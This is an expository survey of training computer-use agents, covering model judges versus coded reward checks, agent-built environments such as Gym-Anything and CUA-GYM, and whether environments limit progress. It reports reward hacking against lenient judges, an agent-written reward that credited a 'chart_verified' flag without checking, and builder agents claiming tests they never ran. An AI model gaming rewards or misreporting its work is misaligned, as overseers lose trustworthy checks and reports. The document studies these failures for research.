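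Wang and colleagues, who built CUA-GYM, cite *ZeroGUI* as evidence that false positives destabilise training, and give this as a reason to use coded checks. This overstates the result, because *ZeroGUI*'s comparison showed lower final scores with less precise judges but did not show that training became unstable.

### Can an agent learn to fool its judge?

Two groups that trained agents with CUAJudge, the desktop extension of WebJudge, reached different conclusions.

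Xue, Liao and colleagues, who built the judge, used it to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B with their method ACuRL. They trained a separate agent for each of six applications, in three rounds of 75 training steps. Each round used 256 new tasks, adjusted to what the agent could already do. They scored the results with the benchmarks' own coded checks, which were not used in training.

| Application | Before training | After three rounds |
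|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 31.1% | 40.7% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 10.8% | 15.6% |
| Thunderbird (e-mail) | 35.5% | 57.8% |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 10.8% | 28.0% |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 17.2% | 24.2% |

The agents therefore learned real skills from the judge's verdicts, though not all of the improvement came from practising the tested application. The five agents trained on other applications also improved on Thunderbird, scoring 38% to 49%.

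Xue, Liao and colleagues also had people check 288 rollouts from different stages of training. CUAJudge's precision was 98% in the first round, 89% in the second and 96% in the third. The researchers conclude that the judge offers no shortcuts an agent can exploit.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *SeekJudge*. They trained agents with GRPO on three groups of OSWorld tasks, using either OSWorld's coded checks or one of three model judges as the reward. The judges were CUAJudge, OS-Themis (which uses several cooperating models) and their own SeekJudge. The coded checks scored every training rollout, whichever reward was used, so the researchers could compare the rise in reward with the rise in measured success. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percentage points over 75 steps.

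| Source of the reward | Rise in passes, according to the reward | Rise in passes, according to coded checks |
|---|---|---|
| Coded checks | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 |

By CUAJudge's scoring, the agent trained on its verdicts improved almost twice as much as the one trained on coded checks, but the coded checks confirm only a sixth of that improvement. CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points below that of the coded checks at the start of training and 17.7 points above it by the end. The judge stayed the same but became lenient because the rollouts changed, so error rates measured before training would have been badly wrong by the end.

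Some of the unconfirmed passes may be real successes that the coded checks rejected. But a 25-point increase in the gap is hard to explain this way, unless the agent happened to learn valid methods that the checks do not cover.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their conclusions. Wan and colleagues used only 12 to 24 training tasks per group, so each task came up at least 25 times, giving the agent many chances to discover what the judge would accept. Xue, Liao and colleagues replaced their tasks every round. When they kept the first round's tasks instead, the agent's score on Impress fell from 34.2% after the first round to 32.6% after the third, which they attribute to overfitting. With new tasks, the score rose to 40.7%. The model behind the judge may also matter. Xue, Liao and colleagues ran CUAJudge on GPT-5-mini, while Wan and colleagues don't specify which model ran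 it in their training experiments.

A weak judge can also mislead training on live websites. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent with three judges. With GPT-4.1, the agent's average success on three benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 68.4%. With an 8-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts, it reached 68.3%. With Qwen3-VL-8B, which had not been trained this way, the agent earned more reward than with either of the other judges but did much worse when tested. The researchers identify this as reward hacking.

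### Can a judge replace coded checks as the reward?

Two experiments have compared judges with coded checks as the reward for the same agents. On phones, the coded checks did better. *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on 42 tasks from AndroidWorld. Its judge compares the agent's result with a screenshot of the completed task in which the relevant parts are marked. Success on the full benchmark rose from 26.7% to 30.2% with this judge and to 32.8% with coded checks. The judge's verdicts were right more than 90% of the time, but training on them produced a little over half the improvement that coded checks did.

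Zhang and colleagues also used StepCritic, an earlier judge that does not see the completed task, to train agents on a separate set of tasks. StepCritic rejected few successes but passed many failures. These agents earned high rewards during training but performed worse in tests than agents trained with the new judge.

On OSWorld, Wan and colleagues found that their judge worked better than coded checks as the training reward, while the other two judges gave mixed results. Coded checks were also used to score the test tasks, and the reported scores are averages over three groups of these tasks and five tests during training.

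| Source of the reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Coded checks | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

SeekJudge turns the rollout into a written timeline, then queries the screenshots one at a time. This addresses a weakness in CUAJudge, which marked more failed rollouts as successful when the researchers added other screenshots to the one that showed the outcome. SeekJudge then scores the whole rollout on several scales and classifies each step, for example as completing part of the task or as a wrong action. The reward combines these scores, so two failures or two successes can receive different rewards.

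Agents rewarded by SeekJudge scored higher on the test than agents rewarded by coded checks, even though coded checks scored the test. The small training set may be one reason. Agents rewarded by coded checks did best on the training tasks but carried less of that success over to new ones. With Qwen3-VL-8B, they passed 56.2% of rollouts in training, compared with 48.9% for agents rewarded by SeekJudge. The coded checks in this experiment also gave no credit for partial progress, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because a version of SeekJudge that gave only pass or fail still led to better results. On slide-editing tasks with UI-TARS, that version led to a test score of 35.9%, compared with 30.4% for coded checks and 38.8% for the full version.

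SeekJudge also depended on coded checks, because Wan and colleagues fitted the formula that combines its scores to about 1,000 rollouts labelled by OSWorld's checks. When, for the slide-editing tasks, they used a formula fitted to other data, the agent scored 36.5%, still better than with coded checks. The result is promising for software where nobody can write good checks, but it comes from small task sets and may not hold with thousands of training tasks.

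### Keeping the judge accurate as the agent changes

A judge tested only on old rollouts may fail on the ones a trained agent produces. *LiteGUI* (2026) reports that the judge it uses to reward an agent's planning agreed exactly with people 90% of the time, with a precision of 81% and a recall of 95%. *LiteGUI* also notes that the judge leans towards approval, and that agreement measured before training does not rule out reward hacking.

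One response is to train the judge on the agent's current behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that WebRL, an early system for training web agents, does this. As the agent finds new ways to look successful, they appear in the judge's training data. This helps only if the labels on the new rollouts are correct. Keeping a judge reliable while an agent trains against it for a long time is still an open problem, according to the survey.

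Yang, Wu and colleagues did something similar for their 8-billion-parameter judge, training it on 12,500 varied rollouts that GPT-4.1 had labelled. On 500 other rollouts from different stages of the agent's training, the judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time. It also saves about $545 in a typical training run, the price of 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1. But because it learned to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts, it probably shares many of that model's mistakes, and measuring how often the two agree cannot reveal them.

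Developers can also watch for the gap that Wan and colleagues measured. They need coded checks or human labels for only a sample of the training tasks, and can inspect the rollouts where the judge's verdict differs from the check or label.

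## Can AI agents build the environments themselves?

AI agents can build environments, invent tasks for them and write the checks. Two projects from 2026, Gym-Anything and CUA-GYM, together produced about 44,000 tasks with little human labour. A single agent does this work badly, so both projects have agents check one another's work, but some faults still get through.

Building an environment is mostly coding, since someone has to install a program, load data into it and write a check. The work also includes opening the program to see whether it shows the right data, which is computer use. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore treat this work as one more task for an agent.

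*We Spent a Year Building Verifiable Training Tasks for GUI Agents* (Wang, 2026) describes how the CUA-GYM team reached a similar conclusion by watching people work. The team asked PhD-level experts to make tasks by hand, and each finished three to five a day. At that rate, one expert would need 26 to 43 years to make the 32,112 tasks now in CUA-GYM. Almost all the experts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to draft, run and repair the reward scripts. The experts mostly kept this loop going, so the team automated their part too.

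### Why one agent is not enough

Aggarwal and colleagues found that even the best agents built poor environments when given only a simple instruction to build them. The agents stopped early, filled the software with placeholder data, left it on the wrong screen, or claimed to have tested things they had not. The researchers suspect that agents lose track of what they still have to do after hundreds of thousands of tokens. When told to reread the guidelines and finish what they had skipped, the agents fixed many of the omissions.

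Wang and colleagues describe a different fault that appears when one agent both prepares the finished state and writes the reward. The reward then tends to retrace the set-up instead of testing whether someone has done the task. In early prototypes, the agent writing the reward could read the set-up scripts. One reward it wrote set a variable called `chart_verified` to true and gave credit for that without checking the chart.

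### Gym-Anything: installing real software

Gym-Anything, published in April 2026, turns existing programs into environments. Aggarwal and colleagues first estimated how much of the American economy depends on each program:

GDP of a program = sum over occupations of (GDP of the occupation × share of its work done on computers × the program category's share of that work × the program's share of its category)

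Suppose an occupation contributes $100 billion, 60% of its work involves computers, 30% of that work uses spreadsheets, and one program has 80% of spreadsheet use. The occupation then adds $14.4 billion to that program's total. Public statistics supply the wages, employment and computer use of about 900 occupations, but a language model with web search estimated how much of the computer work uses each type of software and each program's share of that use. The researchers wanted only a rough ranking, and this method produces one.

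The search produced about 16,600 programs, of which only about 3,400 could run in a sandbox. To qualify, a program had to have a graphical interface, be free, run without an online account, and need only hardware that software can simulate. These requirements exclude much of the software that offices use. The researchers substituted the closest free equivalent where they could, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how well performance on the substitutes predicts performance on the originals.

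They chose 200 of the 3,400. Some had the highest economic weight, and they included others so that the set had software for medicine, science, engineering and every major group of occupations.

Three scripts define each environment. The first installs the program, the second adds realistic data and settings, and the third prepares the starting state for one task. All tasks for a program share the first two scripts, so a new task needs only a new third script. People can also read and edit scripts, while changing a hand-made snapshot means repeating the manual work.

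A creation agent writes these scripts. It studies how people configure the program, looks for real data such as public medical scans or published e-mail collections, launches the software and repairs what fails. It must also collect evidence, including screenshots and logs. An audit agent compares this evidence with a checklist, reads the scripts, and runs the environment itself if necessary. If a screenshot shows an error page, the auditor can tell that the set-up failed even if the creation agent says it worked. The creation agent corrects the faults the auditor reports, and the cycle repeats.

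The creation agents also keep a shared memory of what failed and what fixed it. One agent found that a web platform made of several services needed time to start before its interface would open. After it recorded this, agents waited by default for the services to start on similar platforms. Another agent periodically condenses the notes, because later agents miss details when the notes grow too long.

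For each program, an expensive agent first writes five seed tasks and runs the software to make sure their starting states work. A cheaper model then writes 75 more from these examples without running the software. In a test on ten programs, 88.9% of tasks written from seeds started in the state their instructions described, compared with 55.2% of tasks written without seeds. Without seeds, the model also tended to write tasks that demonstrated the program's features instead of realistic ones.

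Each of the 200 programs had five seed tasks and 75 further tasks, for a total of 16,000. The researchers removed near-duplicates, launched each remaining task, and had a model compare the first screenshot with the instruction. This left 12,103 tasks.

The last test can catch a missing file, but it cannot show that the task is possible. The researchers confirmed by hand that every program launches, but they did not solve all the tasks. They had a strong model attempt each of the roughly 10,000 training tasks up to four times and collected only about 2,000 successful trajectories. Many of the other tasks may just be hard, but some are probably impossible.

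### CUA-GYM: separating the builder from the examiner

CUA-GYM, published in May 2026, focuses more on the reward. Its pipeline first lists an application's features in a tree, with 147 end points for LibreOffice Calc, and writes tasks that cover them. It favours combinations of subject, difficulty and software that the dataset still lacks, and rejects instructions that closely resemble earlier ones.

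Each instruction comes with a description of what the environment must contain. In one of Wang's examples, the agent has to e-mail every client listed on a page in the note-taking application Notion, using a template from Gmail and attaching each client's transactions from a spreadsheet. The description specifies ten clients with e-mail addresses, a template in the "Sent" folder, and two years of transactions.

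Three agents then turn the instruction into a working task:

1. The Generator writes two scripts. One creates the starting state on one virtual machine, and the other creates the finished, or "golden", state on a second machine.
2. The Discriminator writes the reward function. It can read the instruction and inspect both states, but it cannot open the Generator's scripts or working folder.
3. The Orchestrator checks that both scripts ran, that the reward is 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished one, and that the reward code contains no forbidden shortcut.
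4. If any condition fails, the Discriminator reports the fault, the Generator revises its scripts, and the agents try again. The Orchestrator discards the task after five failed rounds.

Wang and colleagues call the restriction on the Discriminator an information barrier. One of their tasks shows what it prevents. The agent must add two scenarios (named sets of values that the user can switch on) to a budget in LibreOffice Calc, an optimistic one that begins with 650,000 and a pessimistic one that begins with 350,000.

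The Generator mistakenly copied the pessimistic values into both scenarios. The Discriminator had taken the right values from the task, so its reward gave the finished state 0.65 instead of 1, with 0.30 for the two names, 0.35 for the pessimistic values and nothing for the optimistic ones. The Discriminator reported the mismatch, and the Generator corrected it in the second round.

If the Discriminator had copied the expected values from the Generator's script, the reward would have contained the same error. The finished state would have scored 1 and the starting state 0, so the task would have looked sound. In training, an agent that followed the instruction would have earned 0.65, while one that repeated the Generator's mistake would have earned 1.

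### What still gets through

Even with the barrier, the two agents can make the same mistakes. The Discriminator can inspect the finished state and copy a mistake from it. Both agents also read the same file of advice about each application. For example, the file includes a note that a common Python library can define a spreadsheet filter, but no rows are hidden until LibreOffice opens the file. Such notes prevent many errors, but a wrong one would mislead both agents.

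Nor do the conditions require anyone to test plausible wrong answers. One task that Wang and colleagues print in full asks for a formula that uses the TEXT function to pad employee numbers to five digits. The check looks for the characters `00000` anywhere in the formula, which leads to these results:

| Formula in the first row, repeated for the others | Employee 42 becomes | Correct? | Reward |
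|---|---|---|---|
| `=TEXT(A2,"00000")` | 00042 | Yes | 1 |
| `=TEXT(A2,"000000")` | 000042 | No | 1 |
| `=TEXT(A2,REPT("0",5))` | 00042 | Yes | 0.3 |

Another printed task asks the agent to highlight expense records whose amounts don't match. The data contain six such records, but the check gives full credit for highlighting if exactly six rows are yellow, even if they are the wrong rows.

Both tasks are in the released dataset, so they also passed a final filter. Models from different companies first voted on whether each task had ambiguous instructions, a faulty set-up or an exploitable reward, which removed about 3,100 tasks. The trial rollouts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed another 1,278, leaving 32,112, or 88% of the tasks that had reached the filter. These rollouts were unlikely to expose the loose check on employee numbers, because a strong agent rarely pads a number to six digits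 when the user asked for five.

The trial rollouts also limit how hard the tasks can be, because the filter removes any task at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 never succeeds. When Wang and colleagues collected demonstrations for imitation training, the same model earned full reward in about half of its rollouts. Many of the tasks would therefore be too easy for training a much stronger agent. Gym-Anything does not require a successful attempt, so it can keep harder tasks, but it may also keep impossible ones.

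Gym-Anything's auditor can also overlook the same problems as the builder. For ten programs, Aggarwal and colleagues compared audits by the model that had built the environment with audits by a different model. Both kinds of audit found all the critical faults, but the different model found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment, mostly minor or moderate. In OpenELIS, a program for medical laboratories, the model that had built the environment accepted the patient data as realistic. The other model read the script that loaded the data and found that the records were hard-coded, although comments in the script attributed them to the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control. The main pipeline used versions of Claude Opus for both roles, so its environments probably contain more faults of this kind.

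### Building 94 replicas automatically

Wang and colleagues first tried to build wrappers around some live services and create accounts by script, but these methods could not supply fresh, isolated copies of the services on demand, so they turned to replicas.

The applications to imitate were chosen using official data on American occupations and an Anthropic index of how people use AI at work. Three agents then built each replica. A Plan Agent studied the real product's documentation and screenshots and wrote a specification covering the layout, the data and a prioritised list of features. A Dev Agent wrote the code. A Web Agent opened the result in an automated browser, tried every interactive element on the list and reported what did not match the specification. The Dev and Web Agents repeated these steps until no serious faults remained.

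The typical replica has about 5,700 lines of code and 14 page types. Some replicas enforce fairly detailed rules. In the replica of Jira, a project management program, a task can move only through permitted stages and cannot belong to another project's work period. The Slack replica lets an agent post, edit and reply to messages, but it has no notifications, online status or company-wide administration rules.

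The replicas also leave out logins, connections to other companies' services, slow networks, rate limits and rare server failures. An agent trained only on them never has to log back in after a session expires, wait for a slow page, or notice that the server failed to save its work. Developers could add random delays and failed saves fairly easily, but realistic logins and connections between services would take more work.

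A replica can also be too easy because it contains too little data. In one published rollout, an agent must change the supplier of certain products in an online shop. The shop has only four products, all visible on one page, and two of them need changing. A real shop might have hundreds spread over many pages. Developers can easily fix this by using state injection to load a larger catalogue.

A wrong specification is harder to detect because the Web Agent checks the replica against that specification, which the Plan Agent wrote, and, where possible, against screenshots of the real product. If the Plan Agent misunderstood what happens after a user closes a project, the Dev Agent would build the wrong behaviour and the Web Agent would approve it.

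CUA-GYM's 110 environments consist of the 94 replicas and 16 desktop applications. Most of the tasks do not use the replicas. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown by subject, only about one task in seven involves a web application. That averages fewer than 50 tasks per replica, although the researchers estimate that each replica could support thousands.

### Other ways to generate environments

Several other projects generate websites in which code can determine whether a task is complete. Wang and colleagues briefly describe three of them:

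- **InfiniteWeb** starts with tasks and tests, and then builds websites that satisfy them.
- **GUI-Genesis** rebuilds parts of mobile applications as small web programs, one for each task.
- **AutoWebWorld** describes a website as a finite-state machine, which is a list of every state the site can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. For example, a shop might move from "basket" to "address" to "paid". With such a list, a program can work out whether a goal is reachable and which actions lead to it, but the list becomes unwieldy for software in which users can do almost anything, such as a word processor.

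WebArena-Infinity, from the team behind the WebArena benchmark, offers ten web environments with checks written in code. Wang and colleagues' comparison also includes UltraCUA, which has many desktop tasks but few environments. In *OpenComputer*, by Wei and colleagues, the task generator proposes goals before it is given what the existing checks can inspect, so that it doesn't produce only tasks that are easy to check. If a program could read the result but no existing check does, an agent writes a new check.

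*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), published by researchers at Alibaba in September, gives the agent a different job, which is to build a working copy of a running application from what it observes. Another program operates the original, records what happens and turns the results into hidden tests for the copy. The correct answers therefore come from the original, and there is plenty of open-source software to copy. Human reviewers check the tests in the 250-task benchmark. The researchers also selected 35,000 high-scoring trajectories for training, but these teach an agent to build software as well as operate it.

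The benchmark results also show how hard it is to copy an application. GPT-6 Astra, the best of ten models, scored 58.1% overall but passed all the coded tests on only 2.8% of tasks. The agents reproduced the fixed parts of an interface more reliably than its interactions and calculated results, so a copy may look right but not work correctly. CUA-GYM's replicas may work better because separate agents plan and test them, and because a training replica only has to behave correctly in the parts its tasks use. Still, the results are a reason to test a replica's behaviour rather than judge it by its appearance.

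| Dataset | Platform | Tasks | Environments | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Genesis | Mobile | 969 | 1 | Coded checks |
| InfiniteWeb | Web | 600 | Not given | Coded checks |
| WebArena-Infinity | Web | 1,260 | 10 | Coded checks |
| UltraCUA | Desktop | 17,000 | 9 | Coded checks |
| *OpenComputer* | Desktop | 1,000 | 33 | Coded checks |
| Gym-Anything | Linux, Windows, Android | 12,103 | 200 | Model judge with a checklist |
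| CUA-GYM | Desktop and web | 32,112 | 110 | Coded checks |
| *RECREATIONWORLD* benchmark | Linux, macOS, Windows, Android, web | 250 | One original application per task | Coded and visual tests |

The figures for GUI-Genesis, InfiniteWeb, WebArena-Infinity and UltraCUA come from a comparison by Wang and colleagues. They list 7,277 tasks and 193 environments for Gym-Anything, without explaining why these differ from Aggarwal and colleagues' own totals. The number of tasks is also a poor measure of how much work a dataset contains, because rebuilding an application can take an agent hundreds of actions, while padding a column of employee numbers takes only a few.

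The table shows a trade-off between variety and the type of verifier. Gym-Anything covers the most programs but relies on a model judge. CUA-GYM uses coded checks throughout but covers a much narrower selection of desktop software.

Developers could also have an AI model imitate the software's responses instead of running the software. Wei and colleagues cite Simia, which uses reasoning models to simulate the environment's feedback to each action the agent takes, so nobody has to install or build the environment.

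The method is harder to apply to computer use, and Wei and colleagues distinguish it from work on real desktop software. The model would need to produce a convincing screen after every click and keep track of every change, so that a deleted message is still missing 30 steps later. A coded check would also have no real database or file to read, so a model would have to judge the result, and it might make the same mistakes as the model that simulated the software.

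### A shortage of good task ideas

Wang reports that once agents could write rewards and build reliable environments, the next shortage was good task ideas. A useful task has to exercise a particular skill at the right difficulty, and its starting environment has to contain the files, messages and records a real user would have. The CUA-GYM team found this harder to get right than the reward, and more important to the result.

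Tutorials, online forums and prepared files helped make the tasks more realistic. But the team has no good method for generating long, difficult tasks that resemble expert work, which requires planning, moving between applications and dealing with unclear intermediate results.

More tasks from the same pipeline may not solve this, because they are likely to have the same patterns. Wang makes a similar point about the replicas, which all come from one pipeline and have the same biases. Wang would like experts in each application to maintain an open library of environments with realistic behaviour and unusual cases.

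## Is the supply of environments what holds computer-use agents back?

Computer-use agents improve when they train on more environments and tasks, and they often do badly in software unlike any they have practised on. Both findings suggest that a shortage of environments slows progress. Calling environments the bottleneck is a stronger claim. It means that an extra million dollars or month of skilled work would improve agents more if spent on environments than on larger models, more computing power, better training methods or better tools.

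No public experiment directly tests whether the supply of environments is what holds computer-use agents back. Most of the evidence shows only that more environments help, which would also be true if something else helped more.

### Practice compared with a larger model

CUA-GYM allows a rough comparison between the effects of practice and model size. Wang and colleagues trained two open models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and tested them on OSWorld-Verified (the corrected version of OSWorld) and WebArena.

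| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before and after | WebArena, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

On OSWorld-Verified, training the smaller model on about 11,000 tasks added 7.6 points. Switching to the untrained larger model, which is about eleven times the size, would have added about the same, 7.7 points. On WebArena, however, training added 3.7 points, while switching to the larger model would have added 13.2.

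One likely reason is that CUA-GYM includes software that OSWorld also tests, such as LibreOffice Calc, where the smaller model made some of its largest gains. WebArena's websites differ from all 94 of CUA-GYM's replicas. The larger model gained only 2.0 points on WebArena, or about 16 of the 812 tasks, which is close to the standard error of a single score.

The gains on OSWorld-Verified are too large to be explained by chance variation in the test, and they come from reinforcement learning. After the imitation stage alone, the smaller model scored about 53%, slightly less than before any training. But Wang and colleagues used only one random seed for each of the largest runs because of the cost, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if the runs were repeated.

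### More tasks or more software?

Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on sets of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, with the same starting model and settings. The largest set produced the highest score, and performance was still rising when the run ended. The other two runs levelled off closer to the starting score. The agent repeats each task more often when the set is small, so overfitting may explain part of the difference, though that would still be a reason to want more tasks.

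A separate experiment tested whether the number of environments the tasks come from matters. Because reinforcement learning would have cost too much, the researchers trained the same model to imitate successful rollouts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, varying the number of environments and the number of rollouts.

| | 3,000 rollouts | 6,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 environments | Baseline | Not tested |
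| 80 environments | Modestly better | Much better |

Moving from 10 to 80 environments with the same amount of data helped modestly. Doubling the data to 6,000 rollouts across the 80 environments helped more. No run used 6,000 rollouts from the 10 environments, so the experiment cannot confirm Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the wider pool brings gains "that trajectory volume alone cannot recover". Such a run might have done nearly as well as the best one, or it might have stopped improving. The experiment also tested learning by imitation, and the variety of environments may matter more or less when an agent learns from its own attempts.

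Aggarwal and colleagues varied both quantities over a wider range, again with imitation. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the successful rollouts from Gym-Anything's tasks. Its pass rate on test tasks rose from 1.6% to 4.4%, and its average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 12.7 to 22.5 out of 100. An untrained model twice its size passed 3.9%.

When the researchers trained on 50, 100 and then all 200 programs, each doubling added about 3.5 points to the average score. Doubling the number of tasks across all 200 programs had about the same effect. Neither trend had levelled off, but each further gain of that size would take another doubling. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.1 on the same test. To match it at 3.5 points per doubling, the small model would need about eight more doublings, or roughly 240 times as much data. A better base model is a more practical way to close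 a gap that large.

### Does practice carry over to other software?

Computer-use agents need many environments if skills don't carry over easily from one program to another. Aggarwal and colleagues tested how well skills carry over by training the small model on a quarter of the programs. Its average score rose by 7.5 points on those programs and by 1.8 on the rest. Training on a quarter or half of the programs produced only 22–27% of the improvement on unseen software that training on all of them would have.

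That supports the case for more environments, at least for small models. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that larger models may generalise better. If so, they would learn more from each environment and need fewer of them.

Wei and colleagues provide some evidence on larger models. They tested eight agents on OpenComputer's desktop tasks and listed published OSWorld-Verified scores for seven of them.

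| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer, tasks completed | OpenComputer, average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 76.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 31.7% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 27.8% |

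GPT-5.4 completed nearly as many tasks on OpenComputer as on OSWorld-Verified, while GUI-OWL-1.5-8B fell from 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified to 5.7% on OpenComputer. Wei and colleagues take the sharp drops among small open models as a sign that these models generalise poorly.

Narrow training probably explains part of this. GUI-OWL, a model specialized for computer use, beats the general-purpose Qwen-3.5-9B by more than ten points on OSWorld-Verified but scores slightly below it on OpenComputer. Its training seems to have prepared it for little beyond tasks like OSWorld's.

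But Qwen-3.5-9B drops almost as sharply, so specialised training cannot be the whole explanation. OpenComputer's tasks are also harder for weak agents, because each has about seven checks and the agent must pass all of them. If the checks were independent, an agent that passed each one 95% of the time would complete 70% of the tasks, and one that passed each 80% of the time would complete 21%.

The strong models may have held up because they are larger, which would weaken the bottleneck claim, or because their developers trained them in more environments, which would support it. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

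Some kinds of training do carry over widely to other tasks. Two models trained on the application-rebuilding rollouts from *RECREATIONWORLD* improved by up to 17.9 points on five other coding and computer-use benchmarks, including OSWorld 2.0. They also checked their own work on the screen more often. *RECREATIONWORLD* reports these gains relative to the first checkpoint tested. The rollouts came from a strong model, Qwen3.8-Max, so the results reflect the quality of that model as well as the quality of the environments.

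### What else limits agents?

Small models still have trouble seeing the screen. Before training, Aggarwal and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model passed 3.2% of tasks in visually simple programs and none in visually complex ones. After training, it passed 7.6% and 1.3%. Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well in complex programs (21.6%) as in simple ones (25.3%). The best models now locate items on a screen reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items in screenshots of professional software, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

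Long tasks remain difficult even for these models. The benchmark page for *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents lose track of information that is no longer on the screen, repeat earlier work and follow outdated plans. The best agents complete almost none of the longest tasks, however many steps they are allowed. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

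In other cases, agents fail because their budget runs out. Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 200 long tasks with a limit of $5 and 500 steps per task, and it completed 3.0%. When they removed the spending limit and allowed 2,000 steps, it completed 27.5% without new training, at an average cost of about $18. Having a second model review the work and point out what was missing raised Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate from 11.5% to 14.0%.

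Some failures happen because the instruction leaves out something the user wants, such as a particular template for a report or a particular folder for a file. *UI-Mate* addresses this by showing the agent a recorded demonstration when it starts the task. On 33 office tasks, one demonstration raised the share the agent completed from 17.2% to 35.4%. The demonstrations were successful attempts at the same tasks, so they also showed the agent how to complete them. Still, practice in a simulated office cannot teach an agent the unstated preferences of a particular user.

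Training methods matter too. In a small experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues with four programs, the student's average score ranged from 15.8 to 25.3 depending on which model provided the demonstrations. That range is larger than the gain they would expect from quadrupling the data. The best teacher was Kimi-K2.5, although it did worse on the tasks than three of the other four teachers. Kimi-K2.5 shows its full reasoning, which may have helped. Amazon's AGI Lab also improved its web agent without new environments, by training it on mathematics and programming.

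Slow rollouts limit how much agents can learn from the environments developers already have. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0. If training waited for a new batch of such rollouts before each update, 100 updates would take at least 67 hours, no matter how many computers ran in parallel. *RECREATIONWORLD* allows up to 20 hours per rollout, and 100 updates with rollouts of that length would take 83 days. Developers can reduce the waiting by updating the model while rollouts are still running, but the agent then learns partly from the behaviour of its older versions.

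These limits are linked to the supply of environments. Agents may lose track of long tasks because they have had few long tasks to practise on. According to *UI-Mate*, developers tend to accumulate short tasks in one program because these are cheap to make. Long workflows, tasks that carry information between applications, and tasks that require recovery from mistakes remain rare. A developer could therefore have tens of thousands of tasks and still lack the ones its agent needs.

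*UI-Mate* sorted its data by skill and added more for skills that had little. Its 27-billion-parameter agent scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, ahead of the much larger CUA-GYM model at 72.6%. The two agents started from different base models and were trained by different methods, so better coverage is only one possible reason for the higher score.

### Do agents need the screen?

Agents that work through commands and code may not need much practice with the screen. Wei and colleagues compared this approach with screen use on 343 OpenComputer tasks in 14 applications that an agent can operate from a command line.

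| Agent | How it works | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Screen | 75.2% | 288 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Screen | 73.0% | 622 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Command line | 67.2% | 141 seconds |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 20 fewer tasks with the command line but took less than a quarter of the time. That would be a good tradeoff for many users, and the shorter rollouts would also make training faster.

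The comparison leaves out the other 19 applications, which Wei and colleagues judged unsuitable for the command line. It also provides little evidence about business software without a programming interface, where an agent still needs the screen.

If agents do more of their work in code, the shortage of screen environments will matter less, and programming environments, which are easier to make, will matter more. *RECREATIONWORLD* argues for agents that both write code and use the screen, since an agent that only writes code cannot see whether the result looks right. Such agents still need environments, with programming tools as well as applications.

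### Would better environments bring a sudden jump?

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues against the view that a large supply of good environments will make AI improve much faster than it has so far. He writes mainly about programming agents, but the argument applies to computer use too.

Greenblatt expects better environments to drive a substantial part of future progress. But he thinks they also drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already includes their effect. AI has improved steadily because of a stream of separate advances, each of which looked exceptional to the people working on it. Without further improvements in environments, progress would fall below the trend.

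He also considers that companies may have neglected environments until recently. If so, he replies, the money they now spend on them will come from other work that was probably almost as useful. This matters for the bottleneck claim because, if companies move money to wherever it helps most, an extra dollar should end up doing about as much good in environments as anywhere else.

One reader of the post doubted that companies can adjust this smoothly when they are short of people and chances to test ideas. Suppliers report that quality control is harder to expand than spending, which supports that objection. Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. That is about 30 times the number of tasks in CUA-GYM, and no supplier is known to be able to make and check that many by hand.

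Another commenter predicted that reinforcement learning would suddenly start to work for computer use once someone assembled an enormous set of visually demanding tasks with clear criteria for success, such as 150,000 computer games with a check for whether the agent had won. The supplier Mechanize makes a broader prediction in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. It argues that models trained in a few environments are brittle outside them, and that training across thousands of varied environments will produce general ability, much as training on vast amounts of text did for GPT-3.

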